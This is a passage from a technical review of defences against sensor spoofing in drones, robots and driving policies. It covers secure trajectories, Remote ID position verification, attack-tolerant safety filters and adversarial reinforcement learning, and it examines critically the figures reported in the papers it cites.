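These choices depend on each other. Suppose an operator recognises a cell with a church 90% of the time and a cell of bare field 40% of the time. If the belief set contains both, the attacker will steer the drone to the field, so the planner can count on only a 40% chance of recognition. A longer route may be better if every cell where the drone might be has a landmark.

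The best time for the first check depended on how early the attack could start. If the attacker could start after the drone's first move, the check was most likely to succeed after three moves, and by the sixth move no route was certain to avoid hazards. If the attacker had to wait until after the second move, the best time was after four moves, and the drone could still follow a route that was certain to avoid hazards up to the sixth.

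With fewer than three checks, the attacker could reduce the drone's chance of reaching the target to zero. With three, the chance was between 33.7% and 94.4%, depending on what the attacker did, so the planner could guarantee only the lower figure.

A successful check also simplifies the calculation, because both sides then know the true position and the rest of the flight can be treated as a new game that starts from a known cell. The program can solve these smaller games separately, even in parallel, and then join them into one model of the whole flight. Each game still grows quickly with the number of moves it covers, as the figures for the first game show.

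| Moves covered | States | Seconds to build the model | Seconds to find a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11,608 | 2.8 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 57,129 | 14.7 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 236,714 | 62.6 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 876,550 | 231.7 | 6.0 |

Each extra move multiplies the number of states by roughly four, so ten moves would require more than 50 million states. Frequent checks keep the belief set and the calculation small, but they take up the operator's time. The study limits this time but includes no penalty for using it.

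As with the earlier planners, the guarantee holds only against the modelled attacker. A spoofer who can shift a move by more than one direction may put the drone outside its belief set. The operator's success rates are also inputs to the model. For this map, Elfar and colleagues assigned these rates based on the features of each pair of locations, and refer to a separate study for rates measured with human operators.

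### When other aircraft report false positions

A drone that knows its own position can still act on false information about other aircraft. US rules require most drones to broadcast Remote ID messages, which give the drone's identity, position and speed, and its operator's location. Small drones often cannot detect nearby aircraft themselves, so they may use these broadcasts to avoid collisions. But the rules do not require proof that a message is genuine.

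An attacker can broadcast the positions of aircraft that do not exist. In *TBRD*, Veara, Moy and colleagues (2025) simulated four drones, each flying from one corner of a 40-metre square to the opposite corner. When an attacker broadcast the positions of five nonexistent aircraft, all four drones changed course to avoid them but still arrived without a collision.

Veara and colleagues propose a remedy: authenticate each message with a secret key, which the sender discloses in a later message, and check that key against a registered flight. In a second simulation, the drones used this system and ignored ten false aircraft.

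Authentication identifies the sender of a message but doesn't show that the message is true. Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026) point out in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* that a drone with a valid key can sign a false position as easily as a true one. This allows a more dangerous attack, in which a real aircraft reports a false position and others fly into its path.

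### From signal strength to a risk region

*Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Webb, Bjorkman and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for this second attack. The planner uses the strength of the radio signal, which depends on where the transmitter really is.

The system first checks whether the strength of an aircraft's signal matches its claimed position. In open space, a signal loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If an aircraft claims to be 100 metres away but is really 200 metres away, its signal arrives 6 decibels weaker than it should. A Kalman filter predicts each measurement from the claimed position, and the system raises an alarm if the difference between the predicted and actual measurements is too large to be noise.

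The second step is to estimate where the aircraft really is. A ground station collects signal strengths from the other drones and finds the position and transmission power that fit them best. The fit has four unknowns (three coordinates and the power), so it needs at least four receivers. Two more Kalman filters then track the aircraft, one using a constant-velocity model and the other a constant-acceleration model. The station combines their estimates, giving more weight to the filter that has been predicting better.

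The result is a best guess x̂ and a covariance matrix P, which describes how uncertain the guess is in each direction. The third step turns these into a risk region, which contains every position x for which

(x − x̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x̂) ≤ c

The left-hand side is the squared distance from the best guess, measured in standard deviations. The constant c depends on the accepted risk. For a 5% risk in three dimensions, c is 7.815, because the sum of three squared standard normal errors is below that value 95% of the time.

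If the standard deviation is 10 metres in every direction, the region is a sphere with a radius of 10 × √7.815, or about 28 metres. Allowing only a 1% risk increases the radius to about 34 metres. If the vertical standard deviation were 30 metres, as could happen when all the receivers fly at similar heights, the sphere would stretch to about 84 metres above and below the best guess.

In the last step, the ground station sends the risk region to the drones, and each drone plans for itself with an MDP. Every half second it generates possible future states, scores them and picks the action with the best total. The goal is worth 200 points, a position inside the region carries a penalty of 1,000, and coming too close to another honest drone is also penalized. The spoofer is not a player in this model, so the plans don't account for how it might respond.

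A risk region covers only uncertainty about the other aircraft's position. Webb and colleagues count any approach within 50 metres as a near-collision. In the 28-metre example, a drone could stay 30 metres from the best guess, outside the region, and still have a near-collision if the guess was exactly right. A designer who wants to guarantee 50 metres of separation has to add that distance to the region.

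### What the planner achieved in simulation

Webb and colleagues simulated package deliveries over one square kilometre of a city, with between 4 and 16 honest drones and one spoofer. The spoofer flew in a straight line, did not try to avoid other drones, and reported its position with a constant offset. The comparison planner treated every broadcast position as correct. They ran each planner 30 times at each traffic level, with the same random conditions. The table gives the average number of near-collisions per run.

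| Honest drones | All, trusting planner | All, security-aware planner | With spoofer, trusting planner | With spoofer, security-aware planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 1.93 | 1.73 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 4.93 | 4.07 | 1.40 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 8.97 | 7.00 | 2.20 | 0.23 |

With 16 drones, the security-aware planner cut near-collisions with the spoofer by 89% and total near-collisions by 22%. Most near-collisions in heavy traffic were between honest drones, and the planner did not reduce those. Drones that swerve around a risk region have less room to avoid each other. With eight drones, the planner increased near-collisions between honest drones from 1.20 to 1.63 per run, which cancelled about two-thirds of the reduction in near-collisions with the spoofer.

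With four drones there was no benefit, because the trusting planner had no near-collisions with the spoofer to prevent. The paper's text says the total was lower at every traffic level, but its figures show an increase here from 0.27 to 0.30, which is too small to matter.

The more serious problem with four drones is the location estimate. Its average error was 240 metres, compared with 49 to 61 metres at the higher traffic levels, and the risk region contained the spoofer only 48% of the time. Four measurements are just enough to solve for four unknowns, so none is left to check the solution. With more drones, the region contained the spoofer 80% to 89% of the time, which is still below the minimum of 90% required for any accepted risk of 10% or less.

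In Webb and colleagues' results, the error was largest with four drones, yet the region was smallest, with an average radius of 82 metres. These results do not support their expectation that the method would fail safely because poor measurements would increase the uncertainty and so enlarge the region. A likely reason is that their filters use the same noise setting however the receivers are placed, so a poor arrangement hardly affects the calculated uncertainty.

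The ground station needed little extra computing. With 16 drones, it used about 7 seconds of processing for 120 seconds of flight, or 15 milliseconds per update. The whole simulation took 222 seconds, compared with 108 for the planner that treats reported positions as true. Because the simulation ran the radio network and every drone's planner on one machine, these times don't show whether a drone's own computer could replan every half second.

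### Can the drones detect the lie in the first place?

Webb and colleagues left the detection step out of their tests. They triggered the alarm themselves five seconds into each run and told the system which aircraft was reporting false positions, so that variable detection times would not affect the comparison. The near-collision figures therefore assume a prompt and correct alarm.

Dickerson and colleagues show that such an alarm may be impossible for some lies. They consider a network of receivers for which the drone's transmission power is unknown, as is the rate at which the signal weakens with distance, which differs between a field and a street. The network can only check whether the measured strengths fit some plausible combination of the two. A bigger lie is not always easier to detect, because if a drone claims to be very far away, its claimed distances from all the receivers are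 almost equal. The unknown power can then explain the average strength, and the unknown rate of weakening can explain most of the differences.

A simulation used six receivers in a ring with a radius of 600 metres and allowed one false alarm in a thousand. After 20 messages, no method of this kind could detect a false position in the worst outward direction with 90% probability, however large the error. A false position in the opposite direction was easy to detect at a few hundred metres, but the probability of detecting it fell below 90% beyond about 7 kilometres. If the receivers knew the transmission power, the limit on the evidence in the worst direction would be about nine times higher.

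Webb and colleagues' planner has one fewer unknown because it assumes that signals weaken exactly as they do in open space. That assumption is least reliable among buildings, where reflections distort signal strength, and their simulation omitted reflections.

False position reports are easier to detect when a drone is moving, because each new position gives the receivers a different set of distances to compare. With 20 messages, Dickerson and colleagues' network could limit how far a drone could misreport its position undetected at 69% of the positions tested when the drone was moving, but at only 55% when it was hovering. A planner can also use movement to detect spoofing of its own sensors, by choosing trajectories that expose it.

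## Designing trajectories and safety filters against spoofed sensors

On a grid, the planner can list every cell where the vehicle might be. Real vehicles move continuously, so an attacker can divert the vehicle by any amount at any moment, and the planner can't list every possible position. A designer can choose a trajectory from which an attacker can't divert the vehicle without changing some sensor reading, or keep the trajectory as it is and check each command just before the vehicle carries it out.

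### Deviations that leave the readings unchanged

*Secure Trajectory Planning Against Undetectable Spoofing Attacks* (Liu, Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2019) studies a robot on a flat surface whose commands set its acceleration, up to a limit u_max. A satellite receiver gives the robot's position, and a radio receiver gives its distance from a base station, based on the strength of the station's signal. The attacker knows the planned trajectory and can replace both the satellite position and the commands, but cannot exceed the acceleration limit or falsify the radio distance. An attack is undetectable if the satellite and radio readings stay exactly as they would be on the planned trajectory.

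Satellite positioning alone cannot protect the robot, because an attacker can hide any deviation by adding the difference between the planned and true positions to the measured position. If the robot should be at (10, 0) but the attacker has driven it to (7, 4), an offset of (3, −4) makes the receiver show (10, 0). This works on every trajectory, so choosing a different route does not help unless the robot has a second sensor.

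The radio distance limits where the attacker can take the robot. The robot must always be at its planned distance from the base station, so it must also approach or leave the station at the planned rate. But it can be anywhere on a circle around the station, which may be far from its planned position. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a robot with an acceleration limit of 1 is parked 1 unit from the station. Within five time units, the attacker can drive it halfway round the circle and stop it there, 2 units from where it should be, while both readings continue to show a parked robot.

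### Why only full acceleration is secure

To keep the distance reading correct, the attacker has to reproduce the planned acceleration along the line to the base station. The attacker can use whatever remains of the robot's acceleration to push it sideways. If the plan calls for an acceleration a along that line, the largest sideways push at the start of the attack is

√(u_max² − a²)

A parked robot has a = 0, so the attacker can use the full u_max. At a = 0.6 u_max, the attacker can still use 0.8 u_max. The robot leaves the attacker nothing only when a = u_max.

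Full acceleration in any other direction is not enough, because the attacker can reverse the part of the acceleration perpendicular to the line. The robot then veers to the opposite side while its distance from the station changes exactly as planned.

Liu and colleagues prove that a trajectory is secure if and only if the robot always accelerates at its limit, directly towards or away from the base station, and never passes through the station. On a secure trajectory, the robot either follows its planned path or produces a reading that reveals the attack. The rule is stricter for a wheeled robot that steers, which must drive at top speed in a straight line towards or away from the station.

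### What a secure trajectory costs

Liu and colleagues compared the fastest trajectory from (1, 1) to (−3, −3) with a secure one. The base station was at (0, 0).

| Trajectory | Time | Largest hidden deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.5 | 8.49 |
| Secure | 3.84 | 0 |

The deviation of 8.49 is twice the destination's distance from the station. The robot could therefore end up at (3, 3), on the opposite side of the station, while its readings showed that it had arrived.

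The secure trip takes about two and a half times as long, but the two trip times are inconsistent with the printed settings. With the stated starting velocity and an acceleration limit of 1, the trip must take at least 4 time units. The time penalty is therefore uncertain. The zero deviation follows from the theorem and does not depend on these numbers.

Secure trajectories also reach few destinations. A robot that starts at rest and accelerates only along the line to the station can never leave that line and must stay on its own side of the station. The robot in the comparison got around the station only because it started out moving sideways. A designer could place a base station in line with a fixed, straight route, but a delivery robot with many customers would need another approach.

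The theorem assumes that the sensors have no noise and that the planner knows exactly how the robot moves. Small departures from these assumptions help the attacker a great deal. If noise hides a 1% cut in the acceleration along the line, the attacker can push sideways with √(1 − 0.99²), or 14%, of full acceleration. If the acceleration limit is 1 metre per second squared and the station is far away, ten seconds of this moves the robot 7 metres sideways and changes the distance reading by only about half a metre. Similarly, if the motors can deliver 10% more than the planner's limit, the attacker can push sideways with 46% of that limit.

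Liu and colleagues point out that noise only makes attacks easier to hide, so a robot with noisy sensors needs at least as much protection as their conditions require. The effect is greatest for slow drifts because, as *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) points out, detectors can miss them for a long time.

Manoeuvres can expose attacks in other cases too. *How Sensor Attacks Transfer Across Lie Groups* (Alisic and Amin, 2026) explains that a vehicle's motion can rotate a false signal relative to the vehicle's true state, so whether an attack stays hidden can depend on whether the vehicle is driving straight or turning.

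### A barrier function for braking

A safety filter changes the planner's command as little as possible to keep the vehicle in a safe set of states. It directly addresses the risk of a collision, which remains even after an attack is revealed.

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. From every safe state, the vehicle must have at least one command for which

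h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

Here γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The safety margin h can shrink by at most a fraction γ per step, so it never drops below zero.

Suppose a car is d metres from a stationary obstacle, travels at v metres per second and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. The distance d is not a barrier function by itself, because a car 1 metre from the obstacle at 20 metres per second has a positive d and no way to stop in time. A better choice is the distance that would remain after full braking:

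h = d − v²/10

At 10 metres per second and 20 metres from the obstacle, h is 20 − 10 = 10. With steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.05, h must be at least 9.5 after the next step. If the planner commands the car to coast, h would fall to 9, so the filter brakes at about 2.5 metres per second squared instead. At 30 metres, h is 20 and coasting reduces it to 19, the minimum allowed, so the filter does not change the command. When h reaches 0, the filter brakes as hard as the car can.

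A false reading defeats this filter. If the obstacle is 20 metres away and the sensor reports 30, the filter lets the car coast. By the time the filter brakes fully, the car is 10 metres too close to stop before the obstacle.

The filter also enforces only the constraint that the designer encodes in h. In *When are safety filters safe?* (2025), Choi, Tomlin and colleagues show that a filter can keep that constraint satisfied while other parts of the vehicle's state grow without limit.

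### Finding the states that fit the readings

If the car has two distance sensors, one reading 20 metres and the other 30, the filter can choose a command that is safe in both cases without identifying the correct reading. Here, that means braking as if the obstacle were 20 metres away. A third sensor that also reads 20 would show that 20 is correct, provided that the attacker can falsify only one sensor.

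*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) turns this reasoning into a general method. An attacker can change the readings of at most s of a vehicle's p sensors by any amount. The set of attacked sensors stays fixed, but the planner does not know which sensors are in it. The vehicle's motion is linear, meaning that its next state is a weighted sum of its current state and command, and the planner knows the weights.

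For every possible group of p − s sensors, the program assumes that none is spoofed and looks for a state consistent with the group's recent readings and the commands the vehicle carried out. If no such state exists, at least one sensor in the group is spoofed. The states consistent with at least one group's readings are the plausible states, a continuous counterpart of the belief set on a grid.

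Whether a false state can pass this test depends on how many sensors the vehicle can lose and still work out its state. To be plausible, a false state must match the readings of at least p − s sensors. At most s of these can be under attack, so at least p − 2s are not. If any p − 2s sensors are enough to work out the vehicle's state, the unattacked sensors can match only the true state, so no false state is plausible. Tan and colleagues credit this condition to *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013). If the vehicle can work out its state after losing any s sensors, but not any 2s, there may be several plausible states, though always finitely many. If it cannot do so even after losing s, there may be infinitely many.

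Similar conditions exist for attacks on commands. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) shows exactly when a vehicle can recover its state if both its sensors and actuators may be under attack. *Path Invariance of a Quadrotor System under Cyber Attacks with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) considers a drone with one compromised motor, but assumes that a detector measures the motor's false thrust at every instant.

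### Choosing a command for several possible states

Tan, Ong and colleagues focus on severe attacks, after which several states remain plausible. Their filter picks the command closest to the planner's that satisfies the barrier condition for every plausible state.

They simulated a vehicle with eight sensors, two each for x position, y position, x speed and y speed. The true value of all four quantities was 1. The attacker made three sensors, one each for x position, x speed and y position, read 2 instead.

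Each of the three disputed quantities could be 1 or 2, but only four of the eight combinations were plausible. A vehicle whose x position changes at a speed of 2 cannot have an x speed of 1, so the x readings had to be either both true or both false. The filter kept all four possible vehicles inside the safe set, where every position and speed lay between −4 and 4, and it changed the planner's commands only when necessary.

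This worked for one set of readings, but a guarantee that covers every possible attack is much weaker. Even with only one of the eight sensors under attack, Tan and colleagues could guarantee in advance that the vehicle would obey a speed limit, but not that it would respect a boundary on the map. When two position sensors disagree, there is no way to tell which is right, and the false one could be off by any distance. The vehicle can always recover its speed, because it can check the speed sensors against the change in position.

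### Flying with a false position

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to noisy sensors and reports a test on a real drone. If the noise has a known maximum, each plausible state becomes a small region instead of a point, and the filter adds a margin large enough to cover that region.

The drone had two copies of each position and speed reading, as in the earlier simulation, and the attacker could falsify one of these eight readings. The drone flew round a square, turning close to the boundary. It flew first with an ordinary safety filter, then under attack, and finally with the secure filter. Each attack changed one reading of the x position. The table shows whether the drone left the square under the ordinary filter. The attacks on the real drone used different settings from those in simulation.

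| Attack on the x position | Simulation | Real drone |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a constant value | Left | Left |
| Adds random noise | Stayed inside | Stayed inside |
| Multiplies by a constant | Left | Left |
| Adds a constant shift | Stayed inside | Left |

The shift was 0.5 in simulation and 1.5 on the real drone. Every time the drone left the square, the secure filter brought it back.

After most of these attacks, the drone resumed its normal route. When the real drone's position reading was shifted by a constant amount, it became cautious on one side of the square. This is probably because the filter can reject a constant position reading, which conflicts with the speed sensors as soon as the drone moves, but a constant shift leaves the speed unchanged, so both the true and shifted positions remain plausible. The square ran from −3 to 3, and the drone's true x position had to stay below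 about 1.5 to keep the shifted position inside it. A shift wider than the square would leave the drone nowhere to fly, since its two possible positions could never both be inside.

The safety proof assumes that the filter can always find a suitable command, which Tan, Sundar and colleagues say is hard to verify. When their filter found none, it made the drone stop and hover, a response the proof does not cover. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that a safe command exists even when the vehicle's control inputs are limited and its estimated state is slightly wrong. But that proof requires a known limit on the estimation error, which a spoofer may be able to exceed.

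The attack in the flight test was also easier to handle than a real one. The second set of readings was an exact copy of the first until the researchers altered it in software, so the two sets had none of the ordinary disagreement between separate sensors. Real vehicles can also have less redundancy than their sensor count suggests. Two satellite receivers on the same drone pick up the same false signals, so one spoofer could falsify both, and a designer should count them as one sensor for this kind of attack.

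### The cost of checking every group

The number of groups rises quickly with the number of sensors. There are 8 ways to choose one attacked sensor from eight, 462 to choose five from eleven, and about 30 million to choose ten from thirty. Finding the plausible states is NP-hard in general, and a filter may have to do it many times a second.

*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025), by Tan, Ong and colleagues, avoids checking every combination of possible values. The method splits the vehicle's motion into components that evolve independently, takes a vote across the sensors on the value of each, and keeps every value with enough votes as a candidate. The safety filter then guards against the most dangerous candidate in each component, even if those candidates could never occur together. With ten components and two candidates for each,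 it examines 20 values instead of 1,024 combinations.

The fast filter is more cautious than slower, exact filters. In a simulation with eleven sensors, five of them under attack, the planner's unfiltered commands took the system out of its safe set. The fast filter and two exact filters all kept it inside, but the fast filter changed the commands more and left a larger safety margin. The sensors in this test had no noise. The simulated system also had a separate control input for each part of its state, which guaranteed that a safe command existed. A car does not have this full set of inputs, since it cannot move sideways on command.

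*Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) shows that a safety filter for a linear system needs only the quantities that appear in its barrier conditions, rather than the whole state. The method does not address attacks, but a designer could use the same idea to decide which readings most need protection.

### Cameras and learned barriers

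Counting attacked sensors is little help if a vehicle depends on one camera. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) instead assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change each pixel. A neural network estimates the vehicle's state from the image, and a verification program bounds the estimates the network could have produced from any image within that limit. Widening these bounds by the network's own maximum error gives a box that contains the true state.

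The filter uses a value V(x) from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats disturbances as an opponent. If V(x) is zero or more, a vehicle starting in state x can stay safe under any disturbance. The filter accepts the planner's command if it leads to a non-negative V from every state in the box. Otherwise, it applies the command with the highest worst-case V.

Rober and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, with a camera image of only 8 × 16 pixels. The filter kept the aircraft on the runway during an attack that otherwise steered it off by changing each pixel value by at most 0.021. Each decision took 0.032 seconds, well within the 0.1 seconds available.

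The proof covers vehicles with one control input, such as the aircraft's steering angle, and attacks weak enough that the box stays small. The filter has to check the second condition during operation. V is computed in advance, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the aircraft's three variables need a million points, and six would need a trillion.

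A neural network can also learn the barrier function. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of possible attack patterns, each a set of sensors that could be corrupted. For each pattern, a Kalman filter estimates the state without those sensors, and the robot looks for a command that is safe for all the estimates. If no such command exists, further Kalman filters, each ignoring the sensors in a pair of patterns, help identify which estimate to discard. Ten patterns would require 55 filters, 10 for the individual patterns and 45 for the pairs.

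Training penalises the network for labelling an unsafe state as safe and for placing the boundary of the safe set where no command can keep the robot inside. It also rewards a large safe set, because otherwise the network could avoid every penalty if it labelled every state unsafe.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues compared their method with a learned barrier that did not account for attacks. In CARLA, a driving simulator, only the robot using the comparison method hit a pedestrian. In a simulated spacecraft rendezvous, only the spacecraft using their method kept a proper distance from its target. Training took 604 seconds for the robot and 1,411 seconds for the spacecraft.

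The test on the robot was fairly easy. The attacker could falsify only the second reading of either position coordinate, and the designers knew this. A robot that ignored both suspect readings would still have had an unfalsified reading of everything it needed.

The guarantee also requires zero training penalty on a set of sample states whose spacing shrinks towards zero. The spacecraft's samples came from cells 1 unit wide, while the zone it had to stay in was only 1.25 units deep. Zero penalty on 4,096 such samples leaves large gaps between them unchecked. Using the robot's spacing of 0.125 in the spacecraft's six dimensions would take about a billion samples.

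### When the dynamics are unknown

All these filters use a model to predict the next state, but their proofs allow for different kinds of model error. Rober and colleagues include disturbances up to a fixed size, while Zhang, Niu and colleagues include random disturbances of known strength. Tan, Sundar and colleagues allow for noise in the sensors but not in the motion, so their proof covers a simplified linear drone in still air. The flights with a real drone are evidence that the filter tolerates some model error, but they do not show how much.

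When no model is available, recorded data can sometimes take its place. Suppose a cart coasts at constant speed and its reported positions are 10, 12, 19, 16 and 18. The third position is clearly false, and anyone who has seen the cart move before can correct it to 14 without an equation.

*Secure Data Reconstruction* (Yan, Markovsky and Lygeros, 2025) extends this to any linear system, including one that responds to commands. If an earlier recording is varied enough, every possible short stretch of behaviour is a weighted sum of stretches from that recording. The program looks for a weighted sum that matches all but at most k entries of the new data. The result is guaranteed to be the true behaviour only if the data would still determine that behaviour after the loss of any 2k entries, much as a vehicle with a known model must be able to lose any 2s sensors.

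For a system that takes commands, this condition limits k to half the number of sensor channels, however long the recording is, because there is no later data to check the most recent step against. A vehicle with eight sensor channels could tolerate at most four false entries in the whole stretch. Yan and colleagues also consider an attacker who controls entire channels. The exact search is NP-hard in both cases, but they give faster approximations that find the true data under certain conditions, and a version for noisy data.

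The earlier recording must be free of attacks because it is the program's only source of information about how the system behaves. An attacker already present during that recording could give the program a false model. The method also covers only linear or nearly linear motion. A car sliding on ice behaves very differently from one on dry asphalt, so a program using a clean recording from a dry road could treat the sliding car's true readings as false.

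## Training neural driving policies against simulated attacks

The learning methods with guarantees keep a table with a score for every state and action. This works for a robot on 63 cells, but not for most vehicles. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) study a car turning left across traffic. Its planner receives 26 numbers: the car's speed and heading, plus the distance, direction, speed and direction of travel of each of the six nearest vehicles. Dividing each number into only ten levels would give 10²⁶ states. Designers therefore replace the table with a neural network, which calculates an action from the numbers and tends to produce similar actions in similar situations, including ones that were not in its training.

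A designer who uses a neural network loses the guarantees. Minimax-Q converges because each update changes only one table entry. An update to a network changes its output in many states at once, so fixing one mistake can cause another elsewhere. When the vehicle and the attacker both use networks, small improvements can also lead to a pair of policies that is far from the best worst case. The existing proofs rely on assumptions that remove these difficulties. For example, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves that its training method, ADV-0, converges if every round of optimisation is exact, which no real training run achieves. A program such as PRISM cannot check the finished policy state by state either, so the evidence for these policies is almost entirely experimental.

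### The training loop

Adversarial training puts the driving policy in a simulator with an attacker and improves them in turn:

1. The policy drives while the attacker changes its readings or commands, within a set limit.
2. The training program adjusts the policy to earn more reward despite those changes.
3. The program holds the policy fixed and adjusts the attacker to do more harm.
4. The cycle repeats for a set number of rounds.

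The attacker is often a second neural network. Some methods instead search directly for the small change in the readings that most damages the policy's output.

The best-known early version is robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. It treats disturbances as the moves of an opponent whose reward is the negative of the policy's own. A 2020 paper on attacks against observations introduced the state-adversarial MDP, in which the attacker can replace the true state s with any nearby reading ŝ. For a fixed policy π, the value under the most harmful attacker is

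V(s) = min_ŝ Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a) + γ V(s′)]

The action depends on the false reading, but its result depends on the true state. Since the policy is fixed, only the attacker makes choices, so finding the most damaging attacker is an ordinary MDP problem, and standard reinforcement learning can train the attacker in step 3. Improving the policy is harder because, as with a belief set, one response has to suit every true state that could have led to a given reading.

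Work on these attacks has continued. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) cites the 2020 paper and a 2021 successor in which the attacker learns too. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) illustrates the benefit of adversarial training with one episode on a grid map. Under attack, the ordinary policy reached one of four goals and the adversarially trained policy reached all four.

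### CARRL: a few attacks at critical moments

In January 2026, Wei and colleagues published a method called criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning (CARRL). It is based on the observation that only a few moments of a drive are dangerous, like the one step beside the stairwell in the corridor example.

At each step in CARRL, the driver earns its speed divided by the maximum speed, and loses 1 point for a collision. The attacker earns 1 point for a collision and nothing otherwise. This is a general-sum game because one side's gain is not always the other's loss. In a zero-sum version, an attacker could take a point from the driver by holding a fast car still for one step. That equals the collision penalty, although a crash that ends the trip also deprives the driver of later rewards.

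The attacker can act on at most 5 steps of a trip that lasts up to 30. At each step it receives the true state, the action the driver intends and the number of attacks it has left. It then decides whether to attack and, if so, what acceleration to aim for. A search looks for a small change to the 26 numbers that makes the driver's network choose that acceleration. The attacker learns which moments are critical because it earns points only for collisions and can't recover a wasted attack. The training program updates the attacker's choice of acceleration only on steps when it attacks, because on other steps that choice has no effect and would add noise.

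Limiting the attacks leaves the driving policy with few attacked steps to learn from. If a sixth of the steps are under attack, a random batch of 64 stored steps contains about 11 attacked ones. CARRL keeps attacked and normal steps in separate memories, called replay buffers, and draws half of every batch from each, so the policy trains on 32 attacked steps per batch while still learning from ordinary traffic.

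The last component is a consistency constraint. For each attacked step, the simulator has both the true readings and the false ones, and the program compares how the driver would act on each. It requires that

average of D(π(· | true readings) ‖ π(· | false readings)) ≤ 0.1

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If both sets of actions follow bell curves of the same width, a divergence of 0.1 means that their centres are about 0.45 standard deviations apart. A penalty on the driver grows while the average is above 0.1 and shrinks while it is below. The constraint applies to the average, so the response at a single moment can still change a great deal. A driver that ignored its readings altogether would also satisfy it perfectly, so the reward has to keep the driver attentive to traffic.

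### What CARRL achieved

Wei and colleagues tested CARRL only on the left turn, using the traffic simulator SUMO. The policy controlled acceleration but not steering. They trained each method five times and tested each trained policy on 500 trips. The baselines were three ordinary learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3), two that include safety in training (SAC-Lagrangian and FNI), and DARRL, which trains against continuous attacks. The table gives collision rates for four of the seven methods. Its first column gives the largest change the attacker could make to any of the 26 numbers.

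| Attack | PPO | SAC-Lagrangian | DARRL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.67% | 18.33% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 82.17% | 31.83% | 51.83% | 3.67% |
| 0.05 | 87.33% | 50.50% | 57.83% | 4.40% |
| 0.07 | 90.00% | 61.33% | 65.17% | 38.67% |

CARRL had by far the fewest collisions under every attack, and its results barely varied between training runs. But raising the attacker's limit from 0.05 to 0.07 multiplied its collisions by almost nine.

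The paper's percentage reductions are differences in percentage points. The claimed reduction of "at least 22.66%" is the gap between 61.33% and 38.67% in the last row. The text also pairs the 3.67% collision rate with a 46.1% reduction, but that reduction comes from the 0.05 row. In the 0.03 row, the gap to the best baseline is 28.16 points.

CARRL kept its advantage when traffic was lighter or heavier than the 0.5 vehicles per second used in training. At 0.3 vehicles per second, its success rate was 26.5 to 41.5 percentage points above the best baseline's. At 0.7, most baselines failed almost every time, while CARRL succeeded on nearly all trips under the weakest attack and on more than half under the strongest.

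With no attack, CARRL, PPO and FNI all completed every trip, but CARRL averaged 10.98 metres per second, 15% slower than PPO's 12.97. CARRL was the slowest of the seven methods in every test, which may explain part of its safety. At the simulator's maximum braking, a car stops in about 8 metres from CARRL's speed and 11 from PPO's. Running PPO with a speed limit of 11 metres per second would show how much of the safety gain comes from slower driving. The experiments also do not separate the effect of the two memories from that of the consistency constraint.

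The attack is fairly artificial. It adjusts all 26 numbers together after the perception software produces them, whereas someone spoofing a LiDAR from the roadside has much less precise control. The results are best read as a test of how sensitive the policy is to small, badly timed errors.

### Zero-sum or general-sum, continuous or rare

Wei and colleagues argue that zero-sum training gives the attacker the wrong objective. They assume that real attackers want to cause crashes. But drivers value speed and comfort as well as safety, so an attacker trained to minimise the driver's total reward may focus on slowing the car instead.

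ADV-0 takes the opposite position. It argues that a driver trained only against attackers that try to cause collisions can get good at avoiding particular kinds of collision and stay vulnerable to everything else. An attacker that minimises the driver's whole reward also finds ways to make the car leave the road or stall in a junction. A stall would be enough for someone who wants to block a road or stop a truck. ADV-0's attackers are other vehicles that drive dangerously, so it does not deal with false readings, but the same argument applies to them.

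Zero-sum games also have a theoretical advantage, because an optimal policy guarantees a minimum reward even under the worst-case attack, as in max-min planning. Doing well against an attacker who only wants collisions doesn't guarantee this. The dispute arises when a designer adds speed to the reward, but not for the missions written as formulas earlier, where the vehicle's only goal is to complete the mission and the attacker's only goal is to prevent that.

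Experiments give modest support for the zero-sum attacker. Across five kinds of test traffic, the crash rate was 25.8% of trips for drivers trained with a version of ADV-0 whose traffic generator did not learn during training, and 27.9% for drivers trained with CAT, a method whose attackers seek collisions. That difference is smaller than the typical variation between training runs.

Training attacks can be rare or continuous. A policy that withstands an attacker who may act at every step also withstands one limited to five steps. Some real attacks are also continuous. A satellite spoofer, for example, can shift a drone's position for an entire flight. But it is hard for a policy to learn under continuous attack. DARRL collided on 18% of trips when nobody attacked. Wei and colleagues also trained a variant of CARRL against an attacker with no limit on how often it could act, and the variant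 did worse than CARRL both without attacks and under rare ones.

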